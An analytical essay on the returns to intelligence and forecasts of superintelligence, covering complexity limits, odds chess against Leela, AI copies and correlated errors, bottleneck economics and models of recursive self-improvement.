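Some sceptics conclude that superintelligence would achieve little more than people do. They argue that most important tasks get harder so quickly as they grow that the best mind will solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals, and gain only slightly more from them. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern lays out this argument and disputes nearly every step.

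### Gwern's reply

The theory usually describes the worst case, but the cases that people need to solve are often much easier. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10^16 different trips, yet Gwern reports that people have solved cases with up to 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1.9 million places around the world that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company.

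People can also get around a hard problem by changing it. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but its owner can put barcodes on the floor to guide it. Gwern adds that machines beat people at Go, even though Go is in theory at least as hard as the problems that supposedly put mathematics out of AI's reach.

These examples show that a problem's theoretical difficulty is a poor guide to whether AI can do something useful, though the guide has some value. One reader of Gwern's essay called theoretical difficulty a decent heuristic, especially when it describes typical cases and approximate answers. Another, lazygraduatestudent, who studies complexity theory, replied that many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory, and that predicting chaotic systems may well be one of them.

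Encryption is a clear case, because its designers look for problems that are hard in nearly every instance. A 128-bit secret key has 2^128 possible values. A billion computers, each trying a billion keys a second, would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A nearly correct key is useless. But Gwern points out that spies get around encryption by intercepting computers in the post, exploiting faults in software or stealing the keys.

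Gwern's other main argument is that a small advantage can decide a contest. His example is a match between Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating, and Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016. Komodo would have about a 94 per cent chance of winning a single game but a 99.8 per cent chance of winning a five-game match. Komodo's advantage is large, but smaller ones also grow with the number of games. A player who wins 55 per cent of games, with no draws, wins about 84 per cent of 101-game matches and 99.9 per cent of 1,001-game matches.

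Superintelligence could be dangerous even if greater intelligence brings diminishing returns. If two companies or armies compete repeatedly and the winner takes everything, being slightly better may be enough. A slight advantage matters much less to the hope that AI will cure diseases, because treating a tumour isn't a winner-takes-all contest. A treatment that works 1 per cent more often saves 1 per cent more of the patients.

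### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Gwern also warned that some supposed barriers depend on conjectures that could turn out to be false. This has very probably now happened to the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The better method in the table takes 1.31^n steps, or about 2^(0.39n). Under ETH, better methods may reduce the 0.39, but never below some fixed number above zero.

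On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved this, as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported. Their methods replace 0.39n with a constant multiple of

n × log log n / √(log n)

As n grows, this becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n, so it eventually falls below 0.39n, 0.01n or any other fixed share.

Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that a check in the Lean proof assistant confirmed a slightly weaker version of OpenAI's result, still enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that outside researchers had not yet verified the proofs at the end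 of October.

Specialists began using the results within weeks. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as false, and *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) reopens an old question "with ETH gone". *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says only that the two companies "claim to refute" the hypothesis.

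The refutation makes no practical difference so far. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method beats the older ones. Even after his improvements, the problem needs about 2^420 rules in a favourable case, and the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. For 3-SAT in general, he estimates 2^(8.6 billion) guests. His paper is a preprint that he wrote with Claude, so the exact figures may change, but both companies also say their methods are not meant for use.

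Most of the theory survives too. Hundreds of results have the form "if ETH is true, no method solves this problem in fewer than a certain number of steps". Brunner and colleagues show that many of them still hold, in a slightly weaker form, under an older conjecture from 1990. That conjecture rules out any method for 3-SAT that takes about 2^(n^0.99) steps, and with a million guests n^0.99 is still about 870,000. The new methods also don't settle whether P equals NP. So AI appears to have removed a limit that researchers had relied on for a quarter of a century, without making any problem of practical size easier to solve.

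### Games with a ceiling

For some tasks, the best possible result is not much better than what people already achieve. Heninger and Johnson say this can happen because a task is so easy that people do it almost perfectly, or so hard that even a superintelligence can't do it well. Noughts and crosses is an easy task where perfect play by both sides always leads to a draw, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw with a careful ten-year-old.

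Games of chance stay hard for any mind. A roulette wheel with a single zero has 37 pockets, and a winning bet on one number pays 35 to 1. If the wheel is fair and the result unpredictable, every player loses an average of 2.7 per cent of what she bets, whatever her system. Likewise, nobody can expect to win more than a third of rounds at rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who chooses at random.

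A limit on how well any mind can do at a task applies only while the assumptions behind it hold. In 1961 the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon took a small wearable computer to Las Vegas to play roulette. They timed the ball and the wheel after the croupier had set them moving, and used these timings, which the usual calculation of the odds leaves out, to predict roughly where the ball would land. Nevada restored the limit in 1985 by banning such devices.

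### Chess without a rook

Chess at odds, in which the stronger player starts without some pieces, shows how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, have made versions that specialise in playing at odds. The project's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event in which 17 players faced a version that started without a rook. Each player had 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move. Although Leela moved much faster and played up to 12 games at once, it won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

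The players' average rating was 2,166, the level of a strong club player, and two were International Masters. Many of the players were young and probably better than their ratings. Prizes gave them a reason to try hard, so the result is better evidence than casual online games, where *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests the statistics may favour Leela.

Leela does even better against much stronger players when they have little time. In blitz games, mostly with three minutes a player plus two seconds a move, it played without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50. It won 39, drew 11 and lost 9.

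Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a harder test. Leela started without its queen, while its opponent gave up only a knight, and the organisers offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat it over 30 blitz games. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize with a score of 20 to 14, after a losing record on his first day.

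These games give real support to people who expect a great deal from superintelligence. Leela starts a rook down, which is a lost position if both sides play perfectly, but its human opponents make mistakes. According to a forum discussion, *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), the odds versions choose moves that give them the best chance against a human, even when a perfect opponent could refute them. In Jerusalem, nobody won with an accuracy score below 97 per cent, as measured by another chess program. A human advantage in money, weapons or numbers might likewise be hard to use against an opponent that keeps creating difficult problems.

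Sceptics can point to how much the extra time helped. From the Jerusalem games, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player rated about 2,400 would break even at the slower speed if Leela played without a rook. If so, grandmasters as strong as those in the blitz games, who scored only 25 per cent, would score about 86 per cent with 90 minutes each. The extra rook and enough time to think would be sufficient for that score, even though the grandmasters would be no more intelligent than before and Leela would still be far better at chess.

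Chess differs from the real world in ways that both help and hinder the AI. Leela has complete information about the board and the rules, so it never has to wait for an experiment or guess what its opponent is hiding. But it can't replace its missing rook or recruit allies during the game, as an AI outside chess might. Its human opponents also can't switch it off or add pieces when they start to lose.

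## Speed, copies and memory

The comparison with Einstein may also understate what AI could do. It is a comparison between individual minds, but a computer system might surpass all of humanity without containing any mind more brilliant than a good scientist's. It could think faster than people, run as a million copies and remember everything it had read. These advantages would matter whether or not intelligence can be ranked on a single scale.

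### Bostrom's three forms

*Superintelligence 5* summarises the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes in his 2014 book. One is speed superintelligence, which can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A lawyer whose mind ran a thousand times faster could do a 40-hour week's thinking in under two and a half minutes.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, such as a million ordinary auditors who between them check the accounts of every company in a country. *Collective superintelligence*, an entry by Leo and Pablo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, explains that by Bostrom's standard the group must vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Today's companies and universities therefore don't qualify, though they already achieve things that no individual could.

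A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. A chimpanzee will never draft a contract, however long it practises and however many other chimpanzees help. Some work may be equally far beyond us but easy for a better mind.

Speed and numbers help with different tasks. Ten people looking for the same fact online will find it only a little sooner than one person, so adding people can't replace speed in that task. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do nearly anything a comparable group can, because it can work through the parts of a task in turn. A possible exception is work that benefits from varied knowledge and approaches. Groups can also be slower than their members. A shop assistant can try to stop a thief at once, but the company may take months to improve its security.

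Bostrom thinks that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. Wilks (2019), in a Gresham College lecture, calls this an odd conclusion. Bostrom's claim is plausible if ordinary scientists could work out how to build a better mind given enough time, since a fast mind or a large group has more time. Extra time won't help if the work requires an idea that no ordinary scientist would ever have.

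### What computers can do that brains can't

Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power, including the speed of input and output. Language models can already take in several books in seconds, whereas a person reading 250 words a minute needs more than five hours for a book of 80,000 words. This speed may have a drawback. Neil Lawrence, whom they cite, argues that people form deep models of the world partly because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine that can handle the raw data has less need to summarise it and may never learn to.

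More computing power can also speed up a machine's thinking, by letting it complete each step sooner or follow many lines of thought at once. Bostrom writes in his book that computer components can run about ten million times faster than neurons. But a machine may need far more steps than a person to reach the same conclusion, so its thinking would not necessarily be ten million times faster.

A computer's working memory can be much larger than a person's, and existing models have memorised large parts of the internet. This should help them find overlooked connections between fields, like Don Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome.

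Engineers can copy an AI exactly, including everything it has learned. Training a surgeon takes more than ten years, and training the next one takes just as long. A company that had trained one AI specialist could start thousands of copies the same day and stop them when the work was finished. It could also move them to faster computers.

Identical copies can share what they learn, too. Training makes many small changes to the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Copies working on different tasks could average these changes, so each would benefit from the others' experience. But leading models mostly stop learning in this way once training ends, and they hardly improved with practice in Epoch AI's board game test. Sharing experience is of little use until each copy can learn from its own. Genewein and colleagues add that a record of someone else's actions may not be enough to learn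 how to act. For example, a video of a driver braking may not show whether she was reacting to a child in the road or a siren behind her.

### A bar set against whole research fields

Because of these advantages, Genewein and colleagues measure superintelligence against tens of thousands of experts, enough to staff a whole research field or a large corporation, rather than against one person. Their definition treats millions of copies as one system if they work together. The experts get ten years, and the system has to beat them in no more than about a tenth of that time. With 20,000 experts, the system would have to do better in about a year than people could with 200,000 person-years of work, compared with the roughly eight years Einstein spent on general relativity.

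The experts are limited to 2010 technology because otherwise they could, in principle, match a superintelligence at any task by building one and letting it do the work. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence working alone does as well as it would with help from a large group of people. They rejected it, partly because it suggests that people would be obsolete, when people would still be needed to direct the AI towards results they found worthwhile.

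An AI could meet the standard even if no single copy were more intelligent than a person. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each sped up by orders of magnitude, would amount to superintelligence. Whether they are right depends on how well more copies and faster thinking can substitute for greater individual ability.

### A country of geniuses

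The best-known picture of this kind is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. At those speeds, a year's work would take about four days to five weeks. The copies could do unrelated jobs or collaborate, perhaps with some groups trained further for particular tasks.

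Amodei repeated this description in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he now compared such an AI to a country of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. That is about 50,000 times the number of people who have ever won a Nobel Prize, which is only about a thousand.

He doesn't expect even this country to transform the world in days, because it would still have to wait for slow experiments. But he thinks biologists could make major discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing, at least ten times as often if there were many more talented and creative researchers. One reason he gives is that many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so separate teams could pursue them at the same time. This is a good argument for having more copies. His other reason is that very few people make such discoveries, and often the same people make several. This suggests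 that each researcher's ability matters a great deal, so a million average biologists might not achieve what he expects from a million geniuses.

### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world's leading chess player, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The World Team chose its moves by vote and had a day and a half for each one. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

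The crowd still played very well. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into any other game, and later computer analysis showed that the World could still have drawn after its 50th move. Three years earlier, Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a team of internet voters. In 1999 the organisers gave the World team expert advisers, a discussion forum and plenty of time.

One of the advisers was Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion. She collected suggestions from the forum, including some from grandmasters, and combined them into one constantly updated analysis. The voters took her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th. The team thus gave one strong player the benefit of everyone's analysis, which is much more than averaging 50,000 opinions. But it also adopted her mistakes, as on move 54, when the voters followed her recommendation to advance a pawn and gave Kasparov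 a forced win. Another adviser had suggested a queen move that would have held the draw.

The Kasparov game is weak evidence about how many ordinary players equal one champion, because it was a single game, the World used chess programs, and Kasparov consulted two other players. A better test would be hundreds of games between individuals and teams of two to four players, all with known ratings. But the difference between the Karpov and Kasparov games suggests that how a group is organised can matter as much as its size.

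### A million copies on one problem

A simple formula shows how quickly the benefit of extra researchers can shrink. Suppose that research output grows as the square root of the number of researchers:

output = √n

If one copy produces one unit of research a year, a million copies produce a thousand units, as much as a thousand researchers who never get in one another's way. Copies might waste effort by trying the same promising idea, waiting for one another's results or unknowingly repeating work. Economists call the effect of such duplication "stepping on toes".

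The square root is an assumption, and the true relationship probably varies between fields. If output grew as n^0.8, a million copies would produce about 63,000 times as much as one copy.

The formula applies to researchers working on the same problem or in the same field. If the million copies split into 1,000 teams of 1,000 working on unrelated problems, each team produces about 32 units, for a total of about 32,000. If every copy works on a separate problem, there is no duplication and the total is a million. Speed doesn't cause duplication either. Under the square-root rule, making one researcher a thousand times faster does as much for a single problem as adding a million copies, if she doesn't have to wait for experiments.

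A contributor to *Superintelligence 5* claimed that extra scientists add almost nothing. By his count, the number of important advances stayed roughly constant between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by three or four orders of magnitude. He blamed a shortage of attention, since scientists can't read most of what their colleagues publish.

The contributor hadn't put his data online. Others in the discussion offered a different explanation, that scientists make the easy discoveries first. A researcher who studied graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that each of his experiments had been much harder than the last. He also doubted that science could keep progressing at its present rate if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. This is a strong objection because the contributor's theory implies that it could.

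These explanations have different consequences for AI. If attention is the main limit, AI copies that can read everything the others write could overcome much of that limit. If discoveries are getting harder, AI will face the same difficulty, but it may be able to add researchers much more cheaply than people can. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. Genewein and colleagues think that if AI could do the research, a company could run about 20 times as many copies within hours by interrupting other work, or within weeks by installing more computers.

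### A million opinions on one question

Adding copies helps even less when they all give an opinion on one question and tend to make the same mistakes. The number of independent opinions that would contain as much information is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of copies and r is the correlation between any two copies' errors.

| Copies | Effective number if r = 0 | If r = 0.01 | If r = 0.1 |
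|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 |

For example, suppose each copy estimates the cost of a bridge and is typically wrong by £10 million. If their errors are independent, the average of a million estimates is typically wrong by about £10,000. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average is typically wrong by about £3.2 million, and asking another million copies makes almost no difference.

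This formula applies to an average of equally reliable estimates whose errors all have the same pairwise correlation. It doesn't apply when copies are searching for an answer that can be checked. If a million copies look for a proof and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of finding it, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A proof checker can then identify the correct attempt, so the failures don't matter. Shared weaknesses still matter, though, because no copy will find the proof if they all overlook the method it requires.

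An AI company can try to make its copies' errors less similar. It can give them different prompts, which may lead them to approach a question in different ways, or have one copy look for faults in another's plan. Models with different training data or methods probably make fewer of the same mistakes. If errors have a correlation of 0.1 between copies of the same model and none between different models, dividing a million copies equally among ten models instead of using one raises their effective number from about 10 to about 100. But variety helps only if the copies remain accurate. Telling half of them to use an unreliable method would make their errors less similar but their average answer worse.

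Discussion can make errors more similar. During Kasparov's game, Krush persuaded another official adviser to recommend the same tenth move she did. It was a good move, but the organisers then asked the advisers to stop coordinating, perhaps to get a wider range of suggestions.

Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far giving copies of one model different prompts can provide the benefits that human groups get from diversity. A correlation of 0.1 may be optimistic for copies with the same training and prompt.

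### What groups of AI agents have done

Anthropic's search for new enzymes, which about 950 copies of Claude completed in 21 hours, shows how using many copies can help. The job suited them because they could examine different proteins separately and a single discovery was enough. The search doesn't show that 950 copies can solve a problem that none of them could solve alone.

Genewein and colleagues list other recent achievements of AI. One project translated about 500,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Another found and checked nearly a thousand weaknesses in the core of the Linux operating system that could give a user unauthorised control of a computer. They describe only one example, a search for new uses of existing drugs, as the work of several agents, whose hypotheses competed in tournaments.

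The code translation and the search for weaknesses also seem to suit large numbers of copies. Programmers can divide both jobs into parts, and software can test much of the result. Genewein and colleagues say that the gains from today's groups of agents often come from working in parallel, not from specialisation, which tends to be superficial. Adding agents can save time but use more computing in total, and the trade-off depends on how well the task divides and how the agents are organised.

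We lack a comparison between a group of copies and a single copy given the same total computing, on a problem that is hard to divide. If the group did much better, its members would be improving one another's thinking, but if it only finished sooner, adding copies would have the same effect as running one copy faster.

### Better equipped or more intelligent

Some critics argue that superintelligence, as usually described, is ordinary intelligence with better equipment. More speed, memory and copies let a machine do more of what people already do, just as a crane lifts more than a person can. On this view, there is no higher kind of thinking for a machine to reach, and a motivated person could eventually understand any sound solution it produced.

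The second claim depends heavily on the word "eventually". Suppose a machine thinks a thousand times as fast as a person and spends a year on an argument. If following the argument takes a tenth as much thought as producing it, a person would need a century. She could understand the argument in principle, but not in time to decide whether to act on it.

The critics may be right that this isn't a new kind of intelligence, but for many practical purposes it makes no difference. A bank under attack from 10,000 tireless hackers of average ability is in danger even if none of them is a genius. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a lead in one or two respects might be decisive. They write on If Anyone Builds It that machines could think tens of thousands of times faster than people, copy themselves and share experiences, even before the quality of their thinking improved.

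The distinction does matter if some problems require a concept that ordinary minds can't form. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, suggests that AI trained mainly on human work may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts from raw data. Genewein and colleagues reply that a large group might still become superintelligent even if this limitation kept each copy near human level. That could be true for the many tasks that need only existing concepts. But every copy would have the same limitation, so a million of them might do no better than one on a problem that needed a new concept.

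## What this means for forecasts of transformative AI

The fifth premise of the single-scale argument is that AI is moving up the scale fast, and the conclusion is that AI becomes transformative soon after it reaches human level. Forecasters can measure how quickly the inputs to AI are growing without a scale of intelligence. They have a much harder time working out how quickly those inputs improve AI's abilities, and how quickly those abilities change the world.

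Genewein and colleagues combine three trends from the past decade. Each year a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before, companies have spent about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms have let developers reach the same result with a third of the computing power. Multiplying these gives an elevenfold annual increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. To be cautious, they round it down to tenfold.

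At that rate, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years. If each equal gain in ability requires ten times as much effective compute, ability rises by the same amount each year. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it also grows a thousandfold in three years. Genewein and colleagues say that progress could follow either pattern or anything in between. Forecasts depend more on what people and machines achieve with the extra ability. That depends on the returns to intelligence, or how much more they achieve when intelligence rises and everything else stays fixed.

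### Marginal returns to intelligence

In economics, the marginal return to labour or land is how much more a business produces when it adds a little of that input and keeps everything else the same. In his 2024 essay, Amodei proposed treating intelligence the same way. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his example of an air force, which gains little from hiring pilots if it has run out of planes. He wants people to ask "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?"

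*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator of the essay's argument, lists the five factors that, according to the essay, will limit AI. Experiments take time, some problems need data that nobody has, some systems are too complex to predict, people may resist a change or have to approve it, and nobody can break the laws of physics. Human approval is the easiest of these to change on purpose, since a government can choose to approve a drug sooner but can't make cells divide faster.

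Amodei expects other factors to severely limit what intelligence can do at first, and AI to find more and more ways around them later. For example, a company that has to wait for a clinical trial might design one that needs fewer patients. But he wrote that AI's work on improving AI would probably have a smaller effect than people imagine, because returns to intelligence diminish there too.

Some readers think Amodei gives the limits too much weight. AI could put more thought into getting around a bottleneck than all of humanity has so far, and they don't see how anyone can be confident that it would fail. Amodei says that the greatest advances in biology come from a few tools that overcome the complexity of living things and the lack of data. If AI invented many more such tools, those two of his five factors would matter less. This is a good reason not to assume that today's bottlenecks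 are permanent, but it doesn't show how long AI would take to remove them.

Chollet has argued that returns diminish for a more basic reason. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, he describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since at some point the ball is so round that further work hardly matters. The search among 1,024 explanations fits this description. An ideal researcher needs ten experiments, so one who needs eleven can't get much better.

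Chollet grants that individual people haven't quite reached the bound. But the bound applies only to how efficiently a mind uses what it has. Even if people had reached it, a company could still run a million copies of an equally efficient mind.

### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that many of the limits on AI lie outside AI systems. In a 2025 guide to their position, published on the site AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when developers build it. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual. They would expect this even if AI kept improving rapidly, so they can accept the fifth premise and still reject the conclusion.

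In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the development and adoption of AI into stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the language model, and companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Some people then start using the product, perhaps to write simple apps, and eventually everyone's habits and organisations adapt. Any of these stages can be slow. According to the guide, air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, although the cost of not replacing it is enormous.

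The guide adds that AI often speeds up work that wasn't a bottleneck, because earlier technology had already made it efficient. In law, opposing lawyers can also use the added speed to compete with each other. If AI lets both sides of a case write ten times as many documents, the court doesn't decide the case any sooner.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself very quickly. One disagreement is about how fast a machine can learn in the real world. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. AI Futures Project answers that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice, so the delay comes from how much data the machines need, and future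 AI may need less.

The maker of a self-driving car has to prove that it is safe, no matter how quickly the car learned to drive. In the United States, crashes kill roughly one person for every 100 million miles driven, so showing that a car does better takes hundreds of millions of miles.

The two groups also disagree about how fast people are adopting AI. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions. AI as Normal Technology cites a survey in which only 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. These figures are now old, and they measure different things. Neither shows how many patients got a different treatment because of AI.

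AI Futures Project has a better argument about who needs to adopt AI. In its scenario, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models, so cautious hospitals can't delay AI's effect on AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI that had improved its own design would still face the same obstacles outside the laboratory. But they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better one.

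They also say that intelligence has no single scale and that power matters more. AI Futures Project answers with a parody argument that no machine can be larger than a person, because nobody can say whether a long, thin snake is larger than one. Yet a jumbo jet is obviously larger than a person. This is a fair point, and it works because the jet is longer, wider, taller and heavier. But the jet's size doesn't tell us how many passengers it will carry next year, which also depends on airports, fuel and demand for tickets.

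Narayanan and Kapoor have made a testable prediction that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the best possible result at both. AI Futures Project objects that professional pundits would have seemed the best forecasters in 1980, and later forecasters have beaten them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people improved because of better data, training and tools, and that AI will be another such tool.

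Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is strong evidence against the idea that expert persuaders are near the limit of persuasiveness. It doesn't quite refute the prediction, because people who give to charity may be doing what they want with their money.

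### How much a bottleneck costs

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 80 go on thinking and 20 on waiting for a test. An AI that thinks ten times as fast cuts the 80 days to 8, so the project takes 28 days and finishes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if thinking took no time at all, the project would still take 20 days, which is only 5 times as fast. In general:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

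Here s is the share of time that goes on thinking, and k is how many times faster the thinking gets.

Amodei expects major discoveries in biology to come at least ten times as often. By this formula, faster thinking alone can't achieve that unless thinking takes up at least 90 per cent of the time. If it takes up 80 per cent, AI also has to halve the time spent on tests, by running them side by side or choosing better ones.

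The fivefold limit depends on what the remaining 20 days of work involve. If they involve interviewing customers, the people who used to do the thinking can help. With five times as many interviewers, the interviews take 4 days and the project finishes 25 times as fast. If the 20 days involve growing cells, extra people don't speed up the work, so the fivefold limit holds.

A project can also use two inputs at once, each of which partly replaces the other. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The higher it is, the more easily one can replace the other. For research that uses labour L and computing power K with equal weights, a standard formula is:

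output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of L × K. Suppose that L and K both start at 1, computing power stays fixed, and AI greatly increases the supply of research labour:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
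| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

A thousandfold rise in labour doubles output if the elasticity is 0.5 and multiplies it by about 32 if the elasticity is 1. A tenfold rise multiplies output by 1.8 or 3.2, a much smaller difference. Records of AI companies' past growth will therefore be weak evidence of which value is right, even though the answer matters a great deal for a future with a thousand times as many researchers.

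Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has applied similar reasoning to the whole economy, calling the tasks that hold back output "weak links". If software accounts for 2 per cent of the economy, and the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else is 0.5, an unlimited supply of software would raise total output by only about 2 per cent. Unlimited supplies of everything in a third of the economy would raise it by 50 per cent. Jones and Christopher Tonetti find that weak links can keep economic growth from accelerating quickly even when machines do most tasks.

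This is a good reason to doubt that the whole economy will change within months of a breakthrough in software. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI will eventually be transformative, because AI and robots may take over the weak links too.

### Can thinking replace computing power?

AI research needs both thinking and computing power, so the elasticity of substitution between the two affects how far AI could speed up its own development. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) depend heavily on the model used. In their baseline model, researchers and computing power replace each other easily, but when they account for the growing size of the experiments that leading AI models require, the elasticity falls to about zero.

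A simple case shows why the second calculation differs so much. Suppose a company gets ten times as many chips, but its latest model also takes ten times as much computing to train. The company can then run no more full-size experiments than before. If progress depends on those experiments, a million brilliant AI researchers would mostly be waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu warn that they had limited data on computing power and wages, and they hope to run randomised trials.

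Tom Davidson and colleagues model the process without this bottleneck. Ord explains that in one of their models the supply of research labour is the available computing power multiplied by A, the efficiency with which AI uses it. With computing power fixed, efficiency then grows as follows:

rate of growth of A = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here λ measures how much progress added researchers contribute, given that they duplicate some of one another's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each improvement more than offsets the added difficulty of finding the next, and growth accelerates. In this model, computing power limits only how many AI researchers a company can run. Someone who accepts Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate would say that the model leaves out the scarcest input, computing power for experiments. Davidson's side can reply that better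 algorithms also reduce the computing power experiments need, and that researchers learn a lot from small experiments. Both replies are plausible, but some effects may appear only in full-size models.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating research labour as a single quantity, because this implies that enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. Under the usual models, for example, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

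He instead divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. AI can improve in capability, by becoming able to do more of the tasks, or in efficiency, by doing more work per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do. With staff and chips fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks, with less computing power for each.

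AI progress accelerated without outside help in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. For efficiency to improve fast enough, each doubling of total research effort must more than double the supply of AI research labour. He estimates that it produces 1.07 doublings, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, each doubling of effort must more than double the most research that the human staff could do with unlimited AI help. He estimates that it produces 3.45 doublings, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

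The human tasks are less of a bottleneck in this model than in the 100-day project. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks. By his formula, if AI could do 80 per cent of the tasks without limit, research output could rise about 62-fold, because all the human researchers would move to the remaining 20 per cent.

His 49 per cent isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he considers only the computing power that runs AI researchers and, as he says, leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments or training. If Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate is right, the true chance is smaller. His figure for capability also comes from METR's time horizon, so it depends on a single measure based mostly on software tasks.

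The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. Progress accelerated in 85 per cent of the simulations where efficiency gains were in the fastest fifth, and in none where they were in the slowest fifth. Published estimates of efficiency gains differ by a factor of ten, so better data on them could change forecasts a great deal.

### The time around the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), distinguish two feedback loops in AI research. Better algorithms can help researchers find still better ones directly. They can also make AI more capable, and the AI then helps find better algorithms. The loop through AI weakens if an AI company runs short of human labour, or of computing power to run experiments and AI researchers. A shortage of data or computing power for training can also hold back the next model.

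Ord thinks most research on these loops has neglected how long each trip around the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. Suppose each trip makes AI 50 per cent better on some measure. If a trip takes three months, AI is about 5 times as good after a year. If it takes a week, AI is 1.4 billion times as good. If a trip still took three months but improved AI by 13 times as much, AI would be only about 3,200 times as good after a year.

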